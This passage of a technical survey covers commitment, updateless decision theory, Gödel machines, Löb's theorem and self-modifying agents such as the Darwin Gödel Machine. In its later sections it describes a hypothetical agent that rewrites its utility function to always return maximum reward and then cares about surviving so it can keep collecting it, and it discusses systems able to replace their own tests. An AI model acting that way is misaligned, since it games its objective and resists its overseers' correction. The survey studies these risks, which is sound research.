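where each s is a possible state of the agent's later tastes or needs, and uₛ(x) is the value of item x in that state. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes the formula with a separate weight for each state, which here is part of uₛ. The states are not part of the description of the problem. We infer them from how the agent ranks menus.

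Suppose the carpenter is moving to a workshop with room for one machine. She would rather take the saw than the lathe, but would like best to store both and decide later. She cannot name a job for which she would choose the lathe. These numbers reproduce her ranking:

| Menu | State 1 | State 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Lathe | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 10 |

She ranks menus like someone who expects she might need the lathe, even though she could not describe state 2. If the numbers also measured money, she would pay up to 2 to store the lathe along with the saw.

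The formula satisfies the axioms. The second axiom holds because enlarging a menu cannot lower the maximum in any state. The third holds because if adding B leaves the total unchanged, it leaves the maximum unchanged in every state, even after we add other items.

For the converse, we can build the states from the ranking. A menu is full if adding any further item would improve it. The third axiom implies that we can enlarge each menu A to a full menu A⁺ that is exactly as good, and that every full menu containing A also contains A⁺. For each full menu F, we create a state in which every item outside F is worth the same positive amount, called F's weight, and every item inside F is worth nothing. V(A) is then the sum of all the weights minus the weights of the full menus that contain A⁺. These menus are all strictly better than A, except for A⁺ itself. We can therefore set the weights in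 order, from the best full menus to the worst, so that the amount subtracted is the same for equally good menus and larger for worse ones.

For the carpenter, this method can give two states, for example one in which only the saw has value, worth 2, and another in which only the lathe has value, worth 1. The totals are then 2 for the saw alone, 1 for the lathe alone and 3 for both, which produce the same ranking as before from different states. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removes this ambiguity by letting the menu items be lotteries.

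They also report that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992). Nehring (1999) similarly treats a preference for flexibility as a sign that people expect contingencies they cannot foresee.

In this model, staying unbound is never worse than binding oneself to a fixed item, but only because the second axiom assumes it. The buyer in Schelling's house sale violates that axiom because he gains by removing an option. A dieter who would rather have no cake in the house also violates it. Dekel and colleagues extend the model to agents who prefer commitment in some contingencies.

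An agent also has to suspect that it is missing something before it will give anything up for flexibility. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) assumes that a person knows there are possibilities she has not thought of, and shows how to distinguish events she has not foreseen from events whose probabilities she is unsure of. The baker who has never thought of contamination may not suspect that she is missing anything, in which case she would give up nothing to stay uncommitted.

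### Revising a commitment after a discovery

An agent that has already bound itself may later think of a possibility that would have changed its commitment. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), worry that commitment races will push early AI systems into this position. They distinguish two kinds of updateless agent. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had known of the possibility at the start, then follows the best policy under that prior.

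The example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that foresees her policy. Alice sees the predictor's move before making her own. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if the predictor goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor goes straight only if it foresees that Alice would then swerve. A "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever it foresees.

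At first Alice has thought only of normal predictors. She therefore commits to going straight whatever she sees, and expects 0. Then the predictor goes straight, which her view of the game had ruled out, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy. Let p be the probability that she now thinks she should have given to this at the start:

| Alice's policy after the discovery | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected payoff |
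|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight anyway | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should swerve if p is above 1/10. If she thought that both kinds of predictor deserved equal probability, for instance, she would swerve.

Open-minded Alice adds the new possibility to her prior, but unlike an agent that updates in the ordinary way, she does not then condition on the predictor's move. Suppose she settles on a p of 5%. Going straight is then worth −0.5 by her revised prior, so she goes straight. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one she sees going straight must be crazy, and she will certainly crash. An agent that updated on the predictor's move would swerve and lose only 1.

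If p is 30%, Alice revokes her commitment and gets −1 instead of an expected −3. Revoking never lowers her expected value under the revised prior, because the old policy is still available to her and the best available policy must be at least as good. Revoking looks worse under the old prior, but she no longer accepts that prior, which left out crazy predictors.

One objection is that a commitment deters less if Alice can revoke it. A normal predictor that knows she is open-minded will go straight to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved for a closed-minded agent. The table already includes this loss. When p is 30%, open-mindedness loses her 1 against normal predictors, which she faces 70% of the time, and saves her 9 against crazy ones, which she faces 30% of the time, for an average gain of 2.

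Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They consider an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever revising would make it exploitable, but reject the idea because such an agent would keep going straight even when p is 30%.

The objection is stronger if opponents can influence p. Someone might adopt a strange commitment just so that Alice would hear of it and give it some probability in her prior. The race to commit would then become a race to make others aware of one's commitments. To resist this, Alice should count as crazy only those opponents who would go straight even if they were sure that she would too. Opponents who go straight because she gives way are normal predictors, and a firm policy would have worked against them. In practice, she may find it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

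The result also depends on how she fills in the missing part of her prior. A popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities she already knew, but this doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Macé and colleagues add that keeping the ratios can be wrong, because a discovery may also be evidence about the old possibilities. For example, a baker who learns that wet harvests can contaminate flour might also start to think a price rise more likely.

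Would an open-minded agent want to bind itself to be closed-minded? Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of these reasons:

- Being open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that it would come to hold beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.
- Others respond differently to the two kinds of agent, perhaps because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate.

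The last reason arises when the environment isn't fair. A closed-minded agent may also have no instructions to follow, for example if it discovers that the rules forbid the act it planned.

### How much to fix in advance

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that there is no general answer to how much an agent's acts should depend on later information. An agent whose acts depend on it can respond well to what it learns, but others may be able to influence the agent through that information. In Chicken, an agent that swerves when its rival goes straight avoids a crash but gives rivals a reason to go straight. Whether the agent should follow this policy depends on its prior beliefs. With the payoffs above, Alice should go straight if p is 5% and swerve if p is 30%.

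Agents that each do what is best by their own priors can therefore clash. Suppose two agents each believe the other is 95% likely to give way to a committed opponent. Each commits to going straight, expecting a payoff of −0.5, and both get −10.

If an agent learns everything first and decides afterwards which information to use, others can still steer that decision whenever it depends on what the agent has learned. If the decision does not depend on that, the agent has fixed its answer in advance.

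Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-proposed FDT, replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and admitted that he had sometimes caricatured such agents as scared of learning. His argument is about whether their actions should depend on what they learn. The agents have to decide this using their prior, and they may decide badly.

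Another commenter argued that information should never hurt an agent, since the agent can always do what it would have done without the information. This is correct as long as we judge by the agent's prior. Soto worries that an agent may have fixed that prior when it knew very little.

A defender of open-minded updatelessness argued that if an agent knows specific reasons why staying open-minded would harm it, and gives them enough weight, the rule itself requires it to stop. If it knows of no such reasons, assuming that open-mindedness is harmful seems arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but whether the agent should stay open-minded still depends on its prior, as Soto claims.

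Soto also doubts that more intelligent agents would escape the problem. He compares reaching an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which does not get easier as one improves. Smarter agents get better at coordinating but also at tricking one another, though he allows that coordination might improve faster.

Soto argues informally, and only against the existence of a rule that suits every prior. A commenter suggested that the difficulty comes from multiplayer games rather than from updateless rules, and Soto broadly agreed. He added that practical solutions for particular agents and environments might make the problem very small, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic.

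### The same coin every week

An agent can also regret a commitment even if it considered every relevant possibility beforehand. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week but depends on a single coin toss. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks the agent for $100 each week. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails.

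Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week, so an agent that follows UDT pays every week forever. Over ten years it pays $52,000 for winnings it knows it will never receive. Demski expects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

He considers a condition he calls eventual learning. At time t the agent follows UDT, using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier time f(t). This earlier time keeps advancing, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. If it takes the coin into account after ten weeks, it pays $1,000 before it stops.

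Under the original prior, paying for all 520 weeks is worth about $2.57 million, while stopping after ten weeks is worth $49,500. An agent that expected to learn in this way would therefore gain by binding itself before the toss to keep paying. An imaginary critic in Demski's post makes this argument, and Demski answers that the original prior may not deserve so much trust.

He asks us to imagine that the prior includes Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to act on what they have learned. Suppose an agent gives Lizard World a probability of q and faces one ordinary mugging on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth R, the agent should refuse to pay on Earth when

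qR > 4,950(1 − q)

If q is one in a million, a reward worth about $5 billion is enough. Years of evidence that the agent lives on Earth make no difference, because UDT keeps using the original q. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior gives some weight to many worlds like this.

Commenters objected that other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour, so the effects would cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case but thought complete cancellation was unlikely. Others pointed out that Bayesian agents have a similar problem with gods who give rewards after death for strange behaviour. Demski replied that UDT has both that problem and the one with the lizards.

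In a reply to another comment, he shows when an updateless agent can learn. An AI system does not know whether rainbows or puppies are valuable, and gives each a probability of one half. It will find out before it acts. Filling its world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. A “nosy” hypothesis also counts what the system would have made in the other possible world. On these assumptions, the policies are worth:

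| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Make the valuable thing | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the worthless thing | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses, each act affects the result in only one world, so the best policy uses what the system learns. Each act counts in both worlds when the hypotheses are nosy, and the best policy is then to make rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable.

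Demski therefore poses the open problem of whether any prior is both broad enough to learn from and free of such entanglements. UDT with such a prior would eventually act like an agent that had learned, and it would have no reason to bind itself against learning.

A different approach is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the heads and tails branches. Suppose the predictor will ask five times, the agent has $500 in either branch, and we choose the policy that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

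| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, although paying five times has the highest expected value. Demski calls the idea "hand-wavy". The agent in the tails branch only loses by paying, so it would have no reason to accept the bargain unless it were part of a larger one.

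Demski's main reason for revising the prior comes from a thought experiment in which we build an AI system to follow UDT with the human prior. We do not know exactly what that prior is. If we had narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe, we would want the system to find out which was right and use it, rather than act forever on a fifty-fifty mixture of the two. He thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to endorse.

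This supports revising a prior that one has come to reject, but it does not clearly support changing one's mind about a coin that everyone agrees was fair. A commenter who had worked on the original form of open-minded updatelessness noted that it revises the prior only when the agent becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set priors. An agent following that version would keep paying, because it would have known about the coin from the start.

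### Facts and calculations

Demski suggests that readers who would still pay every week should replace the coin with a binary digit of π. Before anyone calculates the digit, an agent may give each value a probability of one half, so the expected values are the same as for the coin. But unlike the coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could never have been different, and the agent is uncertain about it only because it has not done the calculation.

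One of Soto's commenters proposes that agents should keep their commitments when they make new observations but act on the results of their own calculations. Such an agent pays when the mugging depends on a coin but refuses when it depends on a digit the agent has calculated. By its earlier prior, refusing loses $4,950 in expectation. In return, the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. In a commitment race, an agent may rush to bind itself because it fears what it would conclude if it thought about its rival, but an agent that always acts on its conclusions gains nothing by postponing them.

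Soto makes two objections. The first is that philosophers such as W. V. Quine have denied a sharp line between truths of logic and truths about the world. The commenter replied that we can still separate what an agent observes from what it calculates internally, and Soto was willing to grant this distinction for the sake of argument. His second objection, which he thinks is more serious, is that rivals may exploit an agent that acts on its calculations, just as a driver in Chicken can exploit a rival that simulates the driver and then swerves.

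The commenter accepts some loss of this kind and suggests that the agent could bind itself beforehand in the cases where calculation would hurt it. Soto replies that the agent would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much about anything.

A commenter on Demski's post also favours keeping to the prior about physics while learning about logic. The commenter believes, but has not yet proved, that a formal version of this position implies something like eventual learning.

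Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty to later work. To apply their rule to a calculation, an agent would have to specify what probability it should have given the answer before calculating it. One half is a natural choice for a binary digit of π, but there is no natural choice for whether a rival's program will back down.

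## Self-modification that requires a proof

A program that can rewrite its own code can bind itself more tightly than a contract could, because the rewrite may delete the part of the program that would have reevaluated and reversed it. A cautious designer might therefore let the program rewrite itself only after it has proved, from its own axioms, that the rewrite is no worse than continuing with its current code.

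### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program of this kind. Its initial software has two parts. A solver acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for a better program to replace the software, and has these axioms to work with:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory
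- what each instruction and each output costs, and which inputs count as rewards
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only that it follows one of many possible probability distributions
- the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own code
- the utility function

The machine can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text. In the standard case, utility is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

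u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the memory, Env the state of the environment, t the present and T the end of the machine's life. The search then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs short programs that each write a candidate replacement and build up a proof. They can extend the proof only with an axiom, a valid inference, or a record of what the machine reads in its own memory.
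2. A checking routine tests whether the latest line of the proof is a target theorem, which states that switching to the candidate at some time t₁ has higher utility than not switching.
3. If it is, and there is enough time left before t₁, the routine sets a "switch bit" to 1 and waits for t₁ to pass.
4. The candidate takes control and may overwrite the solver, the searcher and the axioms.

The target theorem has the form

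u(switch bit = 1 at t₁) > u(switch bit = 0 at t₁)

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will not make things worse. If we treat the rewrite as the commitment and further searching as staying unbound, the machine must prove that V(bound) ≥ V(unbound).

The searcher divides its time among the short programs according to probabilities fixed at the start. If a program with probability 1/1,000 needs a million steps to produce a proof, the searcher finishes it within about two billion steps. Schmidhuber calls this method optimal in order of complexity, since the slowdown due to the 1/1,000 probability does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine may later reduce that slowdown by rewriting the searcher.

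Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber imagines an environment that rewards pressing a lever, and a solver that would begin with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. The machine can prove from simple axioms that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

### What "globally optimal" means

Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 1 a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 a day but would delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching, it would ten days later find another rewrite that earns 5 a day.

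- rewriting now yields 100 · 2 = 200
- searching on yields 10 · 1 + 90 · 5 = 460

The first rewrite is better than the current solver alone, which would earn 100, but worse than the current solver together with its search. The target theorem for this rewrite is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

Schmidhuber calls a switch that passes the test globally optimal because the value of not switching already includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If switching now is worth more, waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile.

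The claim of global optimality depends on the machine's searcher. If that searcher would never find the rewrite worth 5 a day, the one worth 2 a day can count as globally optimal.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. Schmidhuber states his theorem for any consistent axioms, but consistent axioms can be false. A cleaning robot might have an axiom that its battery lasts ten hours when it actually lasts six. It could then prove that longer routes are better, switch to them, and run out of power far from its charger. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the robot recorded an observation that contradicted the axiom, it could prove any target theorem, including one for a harmful rewrite.

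Some real improvements cannot be proven. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must ignore an improvement if the statement that it is an improvement is one of these, or if the proof takes more time or memory than the machine has. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists. He also discusses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. He thinks the theorem matters little here, because a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events.

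### Löb's theorem

The lever-pressing program makes no further decisions, so the machine can prove what it will do. A rewrite that will itself act on proofs is harder to approve, because the machine needs some reason to think that what the rewrite proves will be true.

Let T be a consistent proof system that can describe its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, inside T, that T proves φ. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

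if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains this in terms of trust. A proof system T trusts itself about φ if it proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". The paper concludes from Löb's theorem that T can trust itself about φ only when it already proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

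1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ, since it can check its own proofs. By the meaning of ψ, it then proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
2. Assume that T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Combining this with step 1 gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
3. But □ψ → φ is just what ψ states, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

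### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem obstructs the most straightforward way of building such an agent.

Suppose a controller must keep a water tank from overflowing. Call this goal G. The controller takes an action a only if T ⊢ (a → G), and it must decide whether to install a faster controller that follows the same rule with the same T.

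The old controller knows that the new one will do a only if T proves a → G. To conclude that the tank will be safe, it needs

□(a → G) → (a → G)

for every act that the new controller might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for acts that T already proves to be safe. The old controller would therefore have to find a safety proof for each of those acts itself, and then it gains little from a successor that is better at finding proofs.

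The old controller cannot even prove that the new one will avoid actions that T proves are bad. Suppose T proves that opening the inlet valve fully would flood the tank. The old controller would have to prove that T contains no proof that this is safe in order to show that the new one will never find such a proof. That would amount to proving T consistent, since an inconsistent T proves everything.

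An exact copy of the old controller would cause the same difficulty, because it too would act on whatever T proves. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a model in which this difficulty prevents an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

This problem also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher makes later rewrites arrive sooner, but that helps only if those rewrites are good. Arguing that they will be good because the searcher will have proved it requires T to prove that its own theorems are true. The machine would need another way to show that the speed-up is worthwhile.

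In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent than the agent. The agent could not then avoid the problem by predicting each of their decisions, because it would be unable to do so.

### Remedies and their prices

The remedies that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss preserve only some of this trust. The simplest is to let each agent approve only successors that use a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈.

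If the agent rewrites itself once a day, it reaches T₀ after ten days and cannot approve any more successors that act on proofs in T₀. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. Yudkowsky has compared the shrinking number of remaining rewrites to telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. A stronger system could contain every Tₙ and let the agent choose any n, but after choosing, the agent would again have finitely many steps left.

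In a sequence with no bottom, where T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever, full trust leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose somebody must press a button at some point, and a new agent takes over each day. An agent may leave the button for tomorrow if it can prove that somebody will eventually press it. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will. Since today's agent trusts such proofs, it leaves the button alone. If every agent looks for such a proof before pressing, nobody ever presses the button, although each agent had a proof that somebody would.

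A bottomless sequence is possible if each system proves only that the next one is consistent. This is enough for goals such as "the tank never overflows", at least where a computation can simulate the tank. If the tank did overflow, the next system could prove it by running the simulation, which would contradict its proof that the tank never overflows. A consistent system therefore proves such a goal only if it is true.

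The known construction is odd, though, because it makes the agents' trust in each other depend on a countdown from the first contradiction in set theory, if there is one. Most mathematicians believe there isn't, in which case the countdown never starts, but the systems in the sequence cannot prove this. The method also works only for claims that something never happens, so it does not help with the button, where the claim is that somebody will press it.

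Another remedy, called parametric polymorphism, allows every agent to use the same system. We add to arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each statement φ:

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

These axioms are true for every value of κ. They hold trivially when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the system proves is true when κ is n, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1. Löb's theorem causes no problem here, because the axioms' guarantee that the system's proofs are sound applies only when κ is above 0, and the system cannot prove that it is.

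Now suppose that each controller takes an action only if it can prove that the tank will not overflow in the next κ steps. The old controller considers two cases. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is above 0, the new controller will act only on a proof that the tank is safe for κ steps, so by the axiom the tank is safe for at least κ − 1. The old controller can itself check the tank during the one step it takes to install the new one, which brings the total to κ. The old controller can therefore approve the new one, which can approve another in the same way, without limit.

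This approach requires κ to appear in the goal. The system can prove a statement without κ only if ordinary arithmetic can, because the new axioms add nothing when κ is 0. The obstacle therefore returns for the button. An agent of this kind can rely on its successors to avoid disasters, but not on their proofs that somebody will do a one-off task.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead considers a second agent that only thinks and leaves the acting to the first. The first agent then has to accept only the particular judgements it receives, rather than vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean that some of its code can't be changed, so it would lose the freedom Schmidhuber gave his machine to replace all of its code.

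Researchers can also weaken the notion of belief so that Löb's theorem cannot be derived. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), agents do not always know whether they know something, and their beliefs need only be consistent. But this logic does not describe a Gödel machine, because a machine that acts on proofs in arithmetic can always verify that it has found one, which is what step 1 of Löb's proof needs.

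The obstacle also does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, as Demski and colleagues note, crediting Stuart Armstrong.

### Tests instead of proofs

Recent systems that rewrite themselves do not require a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, even a tool for running tests, which might seem sure to help a coding program, may confuse a language model that is used to a different set-up. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

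Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and can run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement, and edits a copy of its code. The language model itself stays the same.
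3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and gives it more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problems in real Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
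|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The gains carry over to tasks and models that played no part in the search. Progress soon tapered off when the researchers always used the first agent to make the changes instead of letting agents modify themselves. When they kept only the latest version instead of an archive, a bad rewrite made later improvements harder.

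The system does not require each rewrite to score at least as well as the version it modifies. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents. The system can accept such rewrites because its archive keeps the earlier versions, so a rewrite binds it much less than it would bind a Gödel machine that had overwritten its only copy.

A test result is a weaker guarantee than a target theorem, partly because an agent can score well by chance. Suppose 80 rewrites leave an agent no better or worse, so every version solves each task with probability 40%. On 50 tasks, the highest of the 80 scores will average about 57%. Testing promising agents on more tasks, as Zhang and colleagues do, reduces this effect. Even so, the gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the tasks used in the search but 16.5 points on the whole benchmark.

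Tests also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If an agent completes 200 tasks without one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5% per task. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the agent would have to complete about three million tasks without a disaster, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones it meets later. A target theorem has no sampling error, because it covers everything the axioms imply about the machine's future.

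The score may also leave out things the designer cares about. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment if, for instance, the benchmark does not capture safety, and they call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient". They ran their agents in isolated environments and report no evidence of harmful behaviour. A utility function used in a proof may have the same omissions, but it can at least refer to results that no test has yet produced.

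A third difference is that the score measures how well an agent codes now, while the target theorem also covers the rewrites the agent will make later. Zhang and colleagues treat current coding ability as a sign of how good those rewrites will be, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to come closer to the original ideal with a measure based on an agent and its descendants.

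One advantage of tests over proofs is that they can reveal a false axiom. If the cleaning robot had tried the longer routes, it would have run out of power, which would have shown that its axiom about the battery was false. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the behaviour of a program built around a language model, so in practice tests are the only evidence available.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids one problem of self-trust because its agents cannot change the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable. If a system could also replace its own tests, it would have to judge the new tests by the old ones, and any flaw in the old ones could affect which replacement it accepted.

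## Self-modification judged by expected utility

Because of Löb's theorem, the controller of the water tank could approve a faster successor only by proving each of the successor's acts safe beforehand. A controller that estimates probabilities can approve one without these proofs. If it expects 99% of the acts that the successor judges safe to be safe, and expects to do worse with its own slower methods, it installs the successor because doing so has higher expected utility.

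The controller can trust its successor in this way without doing the successor's work in advance. Similarly, a weather forecaster can believe that it will rain on 90% of the days for which she gives a 90% chance of rain, without giving any particular day that chance now. Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski and colleagues point out that he did not prove that any agent that reasons this way would keep its design.

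To prove this, one must show that, by the agent's own estimate, no available self-modification has a higher expected utility than staying unbound. This is the inequality V(unbound) ≥ V(bound), the reverse of what a Gödel machine must prove before it rewrites itself. The designer must supply the proof, since the agent only compares its options.

### Judging the future by present goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. At each step it chooses an act in the world together with the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. Every step of delay multiplies value by a discount factor γ, so the whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). They compare three types of agent:

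| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later acts to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it has chosen to adopt | makes only harmless changes |

Suppose a hedonistic agent is playing chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it does so, it can expect the maximum utility, 1/(1 − γ), whatever moves it makes, so no other plan is better. Everitt and colleagues worry that the agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving this utility, which could make it hard to stop.

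An ignorant agent does not want to change its goals, but it assumes it will keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself. An ignorant Mars rover might drive into a rock that damages its computer, because it expects to drive on as planned afterwards.

A realistic chess player would not use the bug to give itself a constant utility function. It foresees that it would then have no reason to win, and it judges that future by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose acts that are optimal under its original utility function.

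The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent is choosing optimally and considers a new policy that would choose suboptimally after some observation. Its initial policy would do at least as well after every observation, and strictly better after that one. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected value and the agent will not adopt it. Any policy it adopts will therefore choose optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

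Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, regardless of how they break ties. A realistic agent may still make itself faster, or adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

The theorem assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes predictors that read its code. If the agent rewrites itself to one-box before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, the rewrite affects what it later finds in the box. The proof does not work in this case because it uses the same observation probabilities for the old and new policies.

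### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues prove results that also apply when predictors are involved. In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to take particular acts at other observations. Each self-modifying act has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, if the act is a robot soldering its own circuits, the twin is the robot only pretending to solder them.

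We can replace each self-modifying act in a policy with its twin and write in the later acts that the self-modification would have forced. The result, called the effective policy, has the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

Here, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if its earlier decisions always trust its later ones. The same definition of trust applies to people deciding whether to leave an AI system's decisions alone, and to a system that does not try to influence how people correct it.

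They study two versions of updateless decision theory, both of which calculate expected utility from the prior:

- UDT 1.1 chooses the policy π with the highest E[u | my policy is π]
- UDT 1.0 considers each observation o separately, and chooses the act a with the highest E[u | I do a on observing o]

The proof for UDT 1.1 compares any self-modifying policy with its effective version. Both lead to the same outward behaviour, so in a fair environment they have the same expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

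Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles everything in a single calculation, so there is no separate later decision for the agent to trust. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They want a result in which the agent can trust later decisions it can't predict, which is possible with UDT 1.0.

However, an agent using UDT 1.0 may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a red or a green button on each of two turns. Before the second turn, we erase its memory of the first and tell it that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% confident that it will press red on the other turn, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green has an expected value of $1. It therefore presses red on both turns and gets $5.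 It would get $10 if it pressed green on the first turn and modified itself to press green again.

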